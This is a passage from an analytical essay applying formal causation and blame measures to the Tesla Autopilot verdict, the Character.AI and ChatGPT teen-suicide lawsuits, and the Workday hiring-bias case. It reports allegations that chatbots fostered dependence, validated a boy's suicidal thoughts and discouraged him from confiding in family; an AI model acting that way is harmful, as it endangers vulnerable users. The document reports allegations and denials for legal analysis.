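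The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition agree on most simple cases. Both classify every but-for cause as a cause, and each of the merged fires too, except that the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition treats each fire as only part of a cause.

Wright's test and the Halpern-Pearl definition reach the same answer in different ways when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Under Wright's test, Billy's throw is not a cause. His accurate throw and the bottle on its stand may look like a sufficient set, but the set also requires the bottle to be intact when his rock arrives, and it was not. Applying the test therefore requires already knowing which causal process ran to completion. The Halpern-Pearl definition needs the same information, but gets it from a variable in the model.

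The NESS test and the 2001 and 2015 definitions also differ on the polluted river. Firm A dumps 100 kg, firm B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Wright would let the sufficient set contain only part of A's load. With 30 kg from A, B's 60 kg is enough to reach the lethal amount, and A's 30 kg alone is not, so B is a cause. The 2001 definition gives the same answer only if the model lets A dump intermediate amounts, and the 2015 definition does not count B as a cause. The NESS test identifies causes but does not measure how many changes would have been needed to make each one decisive.

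### Proximate cause

A legal cause must also be proximate, which limits liability to harm that the defendant's conduct could foreseeably cause. Tesla argued that a product maker is not liable for merely giving someone an opportunity to be careless. The plaintiffs answered that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee, and that only extraordinary or bizarre conduct by McGee would have relieved Tesla of liability. Distracted driving is neither extraordinary nor bizarre, and Tesla's records showed how often McGee had been inattentive.

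Foreseeability also affects Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, but only by raising or lowering it. Courts use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant is liable at all. Jurors may then consider it again when they divide the fault.

### What the formula gives

The following calculations are illustrations and not findings about McGee or Tesla. Let M be 1 if McGee was not watching the road, T be 1 if Tesla sold the car with the defect, and D be 1 if the crash happened. If correcting either failure would have prevented the crash, the equation is

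D = min(M, T)

Each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1. This is also true if the defect contributed to the crash by making McGee inattentive, since correcting either failure still prevents the crash. A modeller can turn the degrees into shares by dividing each by their sum, which gives McGee and Tesla 50% each. The Shapley value gives the same split.

The couple's decision to stop beside the junction was also a but-for cause. Adding it to the model gives it a degree of responsibility of 1 and reduces everyone's share to a third. The jury's percentages for McGee and Tesla add up to 100, leaving no responsibility for the victims, which shows that the jurors did more than count causes.

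A modeller can still get 67/33 in several ways. One is to suppose that McGee's phone habit and his trust in Autopilot were each enough to make him look away. His looking away still has a degree of 1, but the defect now has a degree of 1/2 under the 2001 definition, because it matters only if the habit is absent. Dividing each degree by their sum gives 67% for McGee and 33% for Tesla. In this model, though, the crash would have happened without the defect, so Tesla would not have caused it under the but-for test.

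Uncertainty about causation produces the same split. If McGee's failure was certainly a but-for cause and the defect was also one with probability p, Tesla's share is p/(1 + p). A jury can hold Tesla liable only if it believes p is more than 0.5, so this method would always give a liable Tesla between a third and a half. On this reading, 33% would mean the jurors were only just persuaded that the defect was a cause.

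A third method is to count failures. Suppose the crash would not have happened if McGee had stayed at 45 mph, or watched the road, or driven a car without the defect. Two of the three failures are then McGee's and one is Tesla's, which again gives 67/33. If the modeller combines McGee's failures into one and lists Tesla's three alleged defects separately, the split becomes 25/75.

These matches are no evidence of how the jurors reasoned. Someone who already knows a verdict can usually find a model that reproduces it. A match is weak evidence for the measure unless the parties agree on the variables before seeing the verdict.

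### Carelessness, knowledge, control and duty

The verdict gives no reasons for the percentages. The obvious explanation is that they reflect how careless each party was, because jurors in Florida assign percentages of fault. McGee took his eyes off a dark road at 62 mph, and even the plaintiffs' lawyer called him negligent. But the jury also found Tesla's conduct bad enough to punish, so it can't have blamed the crash on a reckless driver and an ordinary design mistake.

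Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the driver's larger share undercuts the punitive award. This argument treats a share as if it measured how bad the conduct was. If two parties are both grossly negligent, the less negligent one has the smaller share but is still grossly negligent. The jurors could consistently have believed that both McGee and Tesla were grossly negligent, though their percentages do not show whether they did.

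The case against McGee is weaker on knowledge than on carelessness. He knew he had to watch the road, but he wrongly believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla knew what the system could do, had received the NTSB's recommendations and had data on his strikeouts. It had also commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

A degree of blame can represent this difference, but the result depends on whether the modeller defines the outcome as this particular crash or as at least one crash among all the cars sold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking away as McGee did had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. Suppose also that the defect had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in any particular car, and that Tesla had sold 500,000 such cars. If each failure is a but-for cause whenever it leads to a crash, McGee's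 degree of blame for this crash is 0.001 and Tesla's is 0.00001, so McGee gets 99% of the total. But Tesla could expect the defect to cause about five crashes across all those cars, and its degree of blame for at least one of them is about 0.99.

Who had more control also depends on the period considered. The plaintiffs' own crash expert, Alan Moore, agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla could have acted during the three months before that. Moore suggested that it could have disabled the steering function for a week after three forced shut-offs, and Cadillac already blocked its comparable system on unsuitable roads. The jurors' ranking resembles the NTSB's in Tempe, which also put the distracted person at the wheel ahead of the company. If jurors gave most weight to the last few seconds, their ranking could partly reflect the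 bias toward treating the nearest human as a liability sink.

Breach of duty explains the victims' zero percent better than it explains the 67 and 33. Benavides Leon and Angulo breached no duty by stopping to look at the stars. McGee broke traffic law and Tesla sold a defective product, but there is no common scale for comparing those breaches. McGee's breach consisted entirely of carelessness, whereas a product can be legally defective without any carelessness by its maker if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

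None of the candidates alone yields a two-to-one split. The jurors may have thought both parties seriously at fault and given extra weight to the driver's last chance to stop, or they may have wanted very different numbers and compromised.

### Fault or causal contribution

Lawyers disagree about whether such percentages should measure fault, causal contribution or both. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, recommends considering both the nature of each party's conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, and the strength of that conduct's causal connection to the harm. English courts likewise weigh "blameworthiness" and "causative potency".

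Wright rejected dividing an indivisible injury by causal contribution. Everyone whose conduct was a cause of a death caused all of it, so any percentages must be based on something else, such as fault. The calculation for Card Sound Road fits this view, since the formula gives both but-for causes the same score.

Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold argued the opposite in 1980, proposing that courts divide damages according to how probable each party's act made the harm. Kaiserman's later measure of contribution works similarly. Suppose McGee's inattention would have led to the crash 20% of the time in a car without the defect, and the defect would have led to it 1% of the time with an ordinary driver. McGee's contribution would then be 20/21, or about 95%. That figure is in line with Tesla's complaint that the driver's share should have been much closer to 100% than the jury's 67%.

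But if the defect tends to make ordinary drivers inattentive, its figure should be higher. If it is 10%, McGee's contribution falls to 67%. So the method does not avoid the main dispute at the trial over how much Autopilot affected the way people drive.

Dividing by cause is easier to defend when an injury has separate parts. Moore thought that a timely warning or automatic braking would have prevented the crash or at least made it much slower. Suppose a slower crash would have left Angulo with only a broken bone. The defect then caused all his injuries except the broken bone, and Tesla should not have to pay for that one. Jurors would still need another basis for dividing responsibility for the injuries that both failures caused.

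### What 67/33 is worth under different rules

The same percentages lead to very different payments depending on the state and on who is suing. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so each party pays only its own share. In a state that keeps the rule in full, Benavides Leon's parents and Angulo could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, less a credit for McGee's settlement. Tesla could then have tried to recover McGee's 67% share from him. The rule therefore determines whether the manufacturer or the plaintiffs bear the loss when a driver has little money.

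A driver who sues is in a worse position. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states. The table assumes total losses of $129 million in each case and ignores settlements and punitive damages.

| Claimant | Rule | Tesla pays |
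|---|---|---|
| Bystander without fault | Each party pays its own share | $42.6 million |
| Bystander without fault | Joint and several liability | $129 million |
| Driver with 67% of the fault | Damages fall in proportion to fault | $42.6 million |
| Driver with 67% of the fault | No recovery at or above about half the fault | Nothing |

The last rule, modified comparative fault, comes in two forms. Some states bar claimants who have 50% or more of the fault, and others, including Florida since 2023, bar only those with more than 50%. The difference would matter greatly if courts used rescaled degrees of responsibility, because a driver and a carmaker whose failures were both but-for causes would always get 50% each. An injured driver would recover nothing in states with the first form and half the loss in states with the second, no matter how careless each side had been.

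The percentages may also limit the punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that the court should use the amount left after subtracting McGee's share. That would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million instead, the cap would be $387 million and the award would stand. If Tesla's reading is right and the jury had assigned the company 10% of the fault, the cap would have been about $39 million, even if the jurors thought its conduct just as bad.

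### The European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Under the directive, another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured bystander. Under such a rule, Tesla would owe the plaintiffs full compensation, whatever percentage of responsibility a jury assigned to McGee. How much Tesla could then recover from him would depend on national law.

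When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. If a carmaker installs another company's defective driving software, for example, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either business. The victim can do this before the two businesses divide the cost between themselves, which they still have to do and which a measure of responsibility might help them with.

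The directive also changes who has to prove causation. Once a claimant shows that a product was defective and that the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A crash by an inattentive driver is arguably typical of a system that fails to monitor attention. If so, Tesla would have to prove that McGee would have crashed anyway. On evenly balanced evidence, Tesla would lose under the directive but win in Florida.

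Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because a product is technically complex. If they show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what they have shown. Cummings had this sort of difficulty. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently, because she could not see how the systems depended on each other.

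Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that they have ordered it to produce. Such a rule could have mattered in Florida, where Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek reports that an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The presumption is meant to stop a company from benefiting when it withholds evidence. It doesn't belong in a causal model, because a missing log is not evidence of what the car did.

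All these presumptions can be rebutted, and none of them sets anyone's share of responsibility. If McGee had been the injured claimant, a court applying the directive could have reduced or refused his compensation because of his own fault. The directive doesn't set a percentage of fault at which a careless driver loses the whole claim, so he might have recovered a third of his losses or nothing.

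## Chatbots and teenage suicides: what the companies could foresee

In two American lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents blame an AI company for their son's suicide. Both cases depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. Volvo could make that kind of comparison for the Tempe crash by simulating it with its own braking system switched on, but no such simulation is possible for a teenager's life. Neither case has produced a finding on what caused the death, so the record consists mostly of allegations and denials.

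### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, aged 14. He had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which built and ran the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

*Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to treat as true when deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed. According to Garcia, Google refused in 2021 to release a language model the two founders had developed there, citing its safety policies. Employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's words. The founders left, set up Character Technologies and launched the app about a year later. Google began supplying the company with computing power in 2023. Until the summer of 2024,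 the app was rated for children aged 12 and over.

Sewell wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character moments before he died.

Character Technologies replied that the right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In the motion that George Mason University (2026) quotes, it also argued that product liability does not cover services or ideas and that Garcia had identified no legal duty. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app.

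In May 2025, Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* explains that she treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. On causation, she ruled only that Garcia had alleged enough. Garcia alleged that the chatbots were defective because they seemed human, which led Sewell to read too much into their words.

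The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers and that the company was negligent.

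The central allegations, according to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026), are that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew came out later that month, so it played no part. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review. It already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

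OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* notes that the company listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes.

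The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT directed Adam to help, but they also suggest that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected that he was in danger, which makes it harder to call his death unforeseeable.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' lawsuit among the ChatGPT cases in a coordinated proceeding. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits. The families were still in litigation on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

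### Without the chatbot, or with a safer one

To apply the but-for test, a modeller has to say what would have replaced the conversations. The alternative could be no chatbot, or the same chatbot with a safeguard, such as one that ends a dangerous conversation and alerts a person. The Raines' complaint, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), suggests a third alternative, a "trusted human" who might have shown concern and urged Adam to get professional help.

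The choice affects which evidence is relevant. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts support the claim that he might have died even if ChatGPT had not existed. They are much weaker evidence about whether a safeguard would have saved him, since safeguards may help people already at risk the most. Under the 2001 definition, the conversations have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if they and his earlier condition were each enough to cause his death, and 1 if the conversations made the difference. The chat logs are not enough to establish which is true.

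The result also depends on whether the modeller scores messages or decisions. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which classifies 1,331 AI incidents involving children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that Sewell's conversations could end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a user would have been safe only if at least 200 of the chatbot's messages had been different. Each message then has a degree of responsibility of 1/200. But if one safeguard would have interrupted the conversations in time, the decision to leave it out has a degree of 1.

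Other people could also have acted differently. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, use both deaths to show how hard it is to select causes, and mention parental oversight and the authorities' role in protecting minors. On parental oversight, Garcia's lawsuit alleges that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. If so, her inaction depended on the companies' failure to warn her. A model based only on dependence could still give her and the companies the same score, while a model that includes knowledge would distinguish them by what each knew.

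### When the last act was the victim's own

Each death depended on the boy's own act, so that act has a degree of responsibility of 1, though this does not mean that he was to blame. A company's conduct also scores 1 if changing it would have prevented the death, because the formula does not depend on who acted last or whether the act was voluntary.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. Lawyers call this an intervening act, which is something a person does after the defendant's conduct that helps bring about the harm. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made an exception for cases where the defendant's carelessness caused a mental illness, and the illness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have controlled it, the careless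 defendant was still not liable.

Another exception applies to those whose job includes preventing the act. A hospital that ignores a patient's known risk of suicide can't defend itself by saying that the patient acted voluntarily, because the hospital was supposed to guard against that act. More generally, an intervening act does not release a defendant whose conduct was careless because that act was likely. For example, a garage that gives car keys to an obviously drunk customer cannot escape liability just because the customer did the driving.

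Foreseeability is therefore central to both lawsuits. According to a summary by the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent her, Garcia alleged that Sewell's death was the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct. Judge Conway wrote that releasing the app had created "a foreseeable risk of harm". But she was deciding whether the companies owed a duty of care, and she had to accept the allegations as true. A jury would still have had to decide whether the companies' conduct caused this death. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), Florida's Supreme Court similarly left a jury to decide whether a doctor could have foreseen an outpatient's suicide.

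In California, the Raines may first face a dispute about duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals. The Raines' complaint describes ChatGPT as having become Adam's "confidant and therapist". A court could find a duty by comparing that role to a hospital's, or no duty by comparing it to a church counsellor's. The product liability claims may avoid this problem, since manufacturers owe duties to their users even without a special relationship.

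According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI also relied on foreseeability in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That argument concerns one person's plans, but a company may still expect that some users will come to harm even if it cannot predict what any particular user will do.

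### Measures that include knowledge

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for a party's beliefs by averaging its degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. Later measures focus on how much the party could have reduced the risk by acting differently.

Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed such a measure in 2018. For each alternative the party had, they calculate

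blameworthiness = (risk with the actual choice − risk with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

Both risks are the party's own estimates before acting. If the alternative would not have lowered the risk, the result is 0. N is larger than any cost, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses the party. The modeller repeats the calculation for every alternative and keeps the highest result.

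This measure does not require the choice to have caused harm. A company that released a dangerous chatbot would be equally blameworthy if, by luck, nobody had died. The measure suits a regulator deciding whether a release was reckless, but a family suing over a death also has to prove causation.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers holds a party responsible for an outcome only if its action caused the outcome, under a variant of Wright's NESS test, and it believed that another action would have let it avoid responsibility. Beckers wrote this definition for decisions by AI systems, but it can also be applied to a company's decisions. To avoid responsibility, a party should first minimise the probability of the harm. If several options make the harm equally unlikely, it should choose the one least likely to make it a cause of the harm.

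The second step matters when a defendant argues that the victim would have died anyway. Suppose two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, each certain that the other will not miss. Neither could have lowered the risk of death by not shooting, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both a blameworthiness of 0. Under Beckers's definition, both are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause. Similarly, a company that was certain a user would die whatever it did would have a blameworthiness of 0 under the formula, but could still be responsible under Beckers's definition if its chatbot was one of the causes.

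Neither measure, as described so far, deals with a party that should have known more than it did. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to systems in which an AI model handles most cases and passes uncertain ones to a human reviewer. They judge the model by what it ought to have known. If it should have asked for help and did not, responsibility lies with the model and whoever designed the flagging mechanism, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake.

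If a court accepted the Raines' allegation that OpenAI chose not to flag conversations about self-harm for human review, this approach would make OpenAI responsible as the designer of the flagging mechanism, whether or not a reviewer could have saved Adam. Referring him to a helpline would not count as flagging, because ChatGPT still decided how to respond. The approach is useful for judging how a system was designed, but it cannot replace proof of causation in a wrongful-death case. Qi and colleagues assume that the model should always consider asking for help, but a court would have to justify that standard.

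The claims in *Garcia* required different levels of knowledge. Strict product liability required no knowledge of the defect, and negligence depended on what the defendants should have foreseen. To hold Google liable for aiding and abetting Character Technologies, Garcia had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. So the beliefs a modeller should put into a formula depend on which legal claim the result is for.

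What companies knew can also distinguish between those whose conduct was equally necessary. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips, which would give Google's supply of them a degree of responsibility of 1. An electricity company's supply of power could have the same degree. Judge Conway relied on that allegation, but also on allegations that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and that Google's own staff had studied the dangers, which would not fit an electricity company.

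### A warning and a safeguard

An example with a fictional company and invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. The company runs a companion chatbot and could add a safeguard that interrupts dangerous conversations and alerts someone trained to help. The outcome is that a particular user in crisis comes to serious harm within a year.

At first, the company thinks the risk is 1% without the safeguard and 0.8% with it. Then it receives an internal report that the true figures are 3% and 1%. The company never adds the safeguard, which would cost $20 million. Since N is $100 million, that cost reduces the company's blameworthiness by a fifth.

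| Beliefs used in the formula | Risk without safeguard | Risk with safeguard | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own, before the warning | 1% | 0.8% | 0.0016 |
| The company's own, after the warning | 3% | 1% | 0.016 |
| After the warning, if the safeguard is half as effective | 3% | 2% | 0.008 |
| What proper tests would have shown before the warning | 3% | 1% | 0.016 |

The warning makes the company ten times as blameworthy, although the chatbot has not changed. Halving the assumed effect of the safeguard halves the result. The last row applies if the company had a duty to run the tests. Without such a duty, a company could keep its blameworthiness low by never studying the risk, and an employee who reported the risk honestly would increase the company's blameworthiness.

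The warning doesn't affect causation, which depends on the true risks. Of 1,000 users in crisis, 30 come to harm without the safeguard and 10 with it. If the safeguard never harms anyone, it would have protected 20 of those 30 users, or 67% of them, so that is the chance it would have protected any one of them. If it is half as effective, the chance is 33%. A civil court usually requires more than 50%, so halving the effect makes a claim fail that would have succeeded, while the company's blameworthiness falls by half.

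Blameworthiness here also depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "at least one of the 1,000 users comes to harm", it is almost certain with or without the safeguard, and the company's blameworthiness after the warning falls to about 0.00003. In the Tesla example, a similar change of description raised the carmaker's degree of blame to nearly 1. Using the expected number of people harmed avoids this problem, because the safeguard would lower that number by 20.

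### Who sets the probabilities

The company and the family both have reasons to prefer certain numbers, and the company has most of the data. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets, though her lawyers had reviewed them.

The best evidence of what a company believed is usually what its staff wrote before the harm, but even that can mislead. Goldman points out that Judge Conway could not yet consider whether Google or Character Technologies had fixed the problems that worried Google's staff in 2021. If the companies thought those problems were fixed, the old warnings would be poor evidence of what Google believed when the app was launched.

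Deciding what a company ought to have believed is harder. Scientists can estimate what a test would have shown, but a court or legislature has to decide whether the company should have paid for it. A court or legislature also has to choose N, which determines how far a company's costs can excuse a risk to its users, because a modeller who chose it alone would be making a moral judgement on everyone else's behalf.

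The effect of a safeguard is partly a scientific question, but the evidence will often be weak. A company can measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not how often people come to harm as a result. It would be unethical to withhold a promising safeguard from users in crisis just to compare the results. The company could compare users before and after it introduces the safeguard, but the users and the model may change at the same time. Incident reports can't provide the missing evidence either. Jiao and colleagues avoid causal claims, and their coders agreed only moderately about which kind of failure was behind each incident.

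For these reasons, it is better to report ranges than single numbers. Suppose experts agree that the safeguard would lower the 3% risk, but their estimates of the remaining risk run from 1% to 2.5%. The company's blameworthiness is then between 0.004 and 0.016, and the chance that the safeguard would have saved a particular victim is between 17% and 67%. Using the midpoint of the experts' estimates gives a 42% chance, so the family seems to lose its case even though the evidence leaves the question open.

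Even perfect statistics would leave some uncertainty. The 67% figure assumes that the safeguard harms nobody, but a user might feel abandoned when a chatbot suddenly ends a conversation. If the 10 users who come to harm with the safeguard would all have been safe without it, then it would save all 30 users who come to harm without it. The totals are the same either way, so the true chance could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out general limits of this kind in 2000.

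One drawback of ranges is that a defendant can widen them by hiring a sceptical expert, but they also show when the experts' disagreement matters. If the whole range is above 50%, the family should win on causation whichever expert is right. If the range spans 50%, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. In Florida and California the family normally has it, whereas the European presumptions can shift it to the company that holds the logs.

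## Hiring software: dividing fault between developer and deployer

Each chatbot lawsuit begins with one death, but a lawsuit over hiring software can begin with a pattern, such as a tool that rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. The pattern may be clear across thousands of applications even if nobody can tell which applicants would otherwise have passed. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, raises this problem. It also involves a developer that supplies screening software and many employers, the deployers, that decide how to use it.

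### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers handle job applications, in 2023. He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026). Mobley relies on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. He alleges disparate impact based on race, age and disability, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

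Federal employment laws mainly bind employers, and Mobley did not allege that Workday was his employer. Judge Rita Lin still let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes that decision partly to a desire to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the vendor could reply that it had rejected nobody. The judge also found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That was enough for the claim to proceed, but it did not establish that the tools discriminate.

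In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that she identified a single policy (using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people) and a shared question about its effect on older applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday also argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts take that view, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin allowed the claims anyway, and in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.).

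The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the judge to reject nationwide classes and break up the group suing over age discrimination. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

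### A pattern without identifiable victims

To belong to the age-discrimination group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over contain no ages. The lack of an age analysis is a gap in the evidence and does not show that the software treats all ages alike.

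Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because most applications fail everywhere, so an applicant would expect many rejections from both groups even if the software made them more frequent in one. Comparing rejection rates would be more informative, if the jobs and applicants were similar.

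If such a comparison revealed a disparity, that would be evidence of a tendency, but a measure of responsibility scores single events. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the tendency relates to a single event.

A screening tool rejects 1,000 applicants over 40. Lawful screening would have rejected 600 of them and given the other 400 an interview. The records don't show which applicants would have been interviewed.

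Unlawful screening deprived 400 of the 1,000 applicants of an interview. For any one applicant, it either made the difference or did not, and the chance that it did is 40%. Lawyers call this chance the probability of causation. It is also the expected degree of responsibility, if the degree is 1 for the 400 and 0 for the other 600, but this does not mean that the tool was 40% responsible for any one applicant's rejection.

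The score of 0 for the 600 is open to dispute because the tool rejected them before a recruiter could, which is a case of pre-emption. Under the 2001 definition, the tool could have a degree of 1/2 for each of the 600, which would raise the expected degree to 0.7. That figure reflects how the rejections came about, whereas damages depend on what the applicants lost, and the 600 would not have been given interviews under lawful screening either.

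If a lost interview is worth $10,000, the real loss is $4 million. The amount the defendants pay depends on how the court handles the uncertainty.

| Rule | Each applicant receives | Defendants pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants must prove that causation is more likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damages are proportional to the probability of causation | $4,000 | $4 million |
| Defendants must prove that an applicant would have failed anyway | $10,000 | $10 million |

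The main attraction of proportional recovery is that defendants pay exactly for the harm they did, but it pays every applicant the wrong amount. The 600 applicants who lost nothing each get $4,000, and the 400 who lost interviews each get $6,000 too little. But the usual rule can also overcharge defendants. If unlawful screening had deprived 600 applicants of interviews, the probability would be 60%, all 1,000 applicants would win, and the defendants would pay $10 million for a loss of $6 million.

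American courts already depart from the usual rule in some discrimination cases. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), an intentional discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff proves a general pattern of discrimination, the employer must show it had lawful reasons for rejecting a particular applicant. Courts have also divided back pay proportionally among applicants when more of them had claims than there were jobs.

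### Where the 40% comes from

The probability of causation depends on which group of applicants it is calculated for, and someone has to choose that group. Suppose half of the 1,000 applied to employers that relied heavily on the tool, and it made the difference for 350 of those 500. The other half applied to employers that mostly ignored it, and it made the difference for 50 of those 500. The total is still 400, so if all 1,000 are treated as one group, the probability is 40% and nobody gets anything under the usual rule. If the halves are treated separately, the probability is 70% in the first and 10% in the second, so all 500 applicants in the first half win $10,000 each and those in the second get nothing.

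Workday argued that a court could judge its role only job by job. If employers configured the features very differently, an average across all employers is a poor guide to any one applicant's case. But separating the employers would not necessarily favour Workday, because some applicants might then have a much stronger case than the average.

Rejection rates also don't show that lawful screening would have rejected 600 of these 1,000 people. Suppose 2,000 people over 40 applied, the tool rejected 1,000, and lawful screening would have rejected 600 of the 2,000. If all 600 are among the 1,000, then 400 people lost an interview because of the tool. But a different tool ranks people differently. In the extreme case, all 600 would come from the applicants the tool passed, and lawful screening would have given all 1,000 rejected applicants an interview. The probability of causation is therefore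 between 40% and 100%, the same kind of range as for the chatbot safeguard. An expert could narrow the range by running a corrected tool on the original applications, but would need those applications, the old model and agreement on what "corrected" means.

The result also depends on whether the outcome being measured is a lost interview or a lost job. If each of the 400 had a one in ten chance of getting hired after an interview, unlawful screening deprived them of about 40 jobs, and the chance that a given rejected applicant lost a job because of it is 4%. Other people presumably got those jobs, so a model based only on how many people found work could show no harm.

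### The score and the cut-off

So far we have treated the defendants as a single party. Now suppose the vendor supplies a score for each applicant, and the employer sets a cut-off and interviews nobody who scores below it. The scores are unfairly low for older applicants. The cut-off is higher than the job requires, and it would exclude older applicants disproportionately even if the scores were fair, perhaps because fewer of them hold a recent certificate.

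The 400 then fall into three groups. A fair score would have got 200 of them an interview, but a lower cut-off would not. Another 100 would have got one only with a lower cut-off. Either change would have been enough for the remaining 100, so the score and the cut-off were both but-for causes of their rejection.

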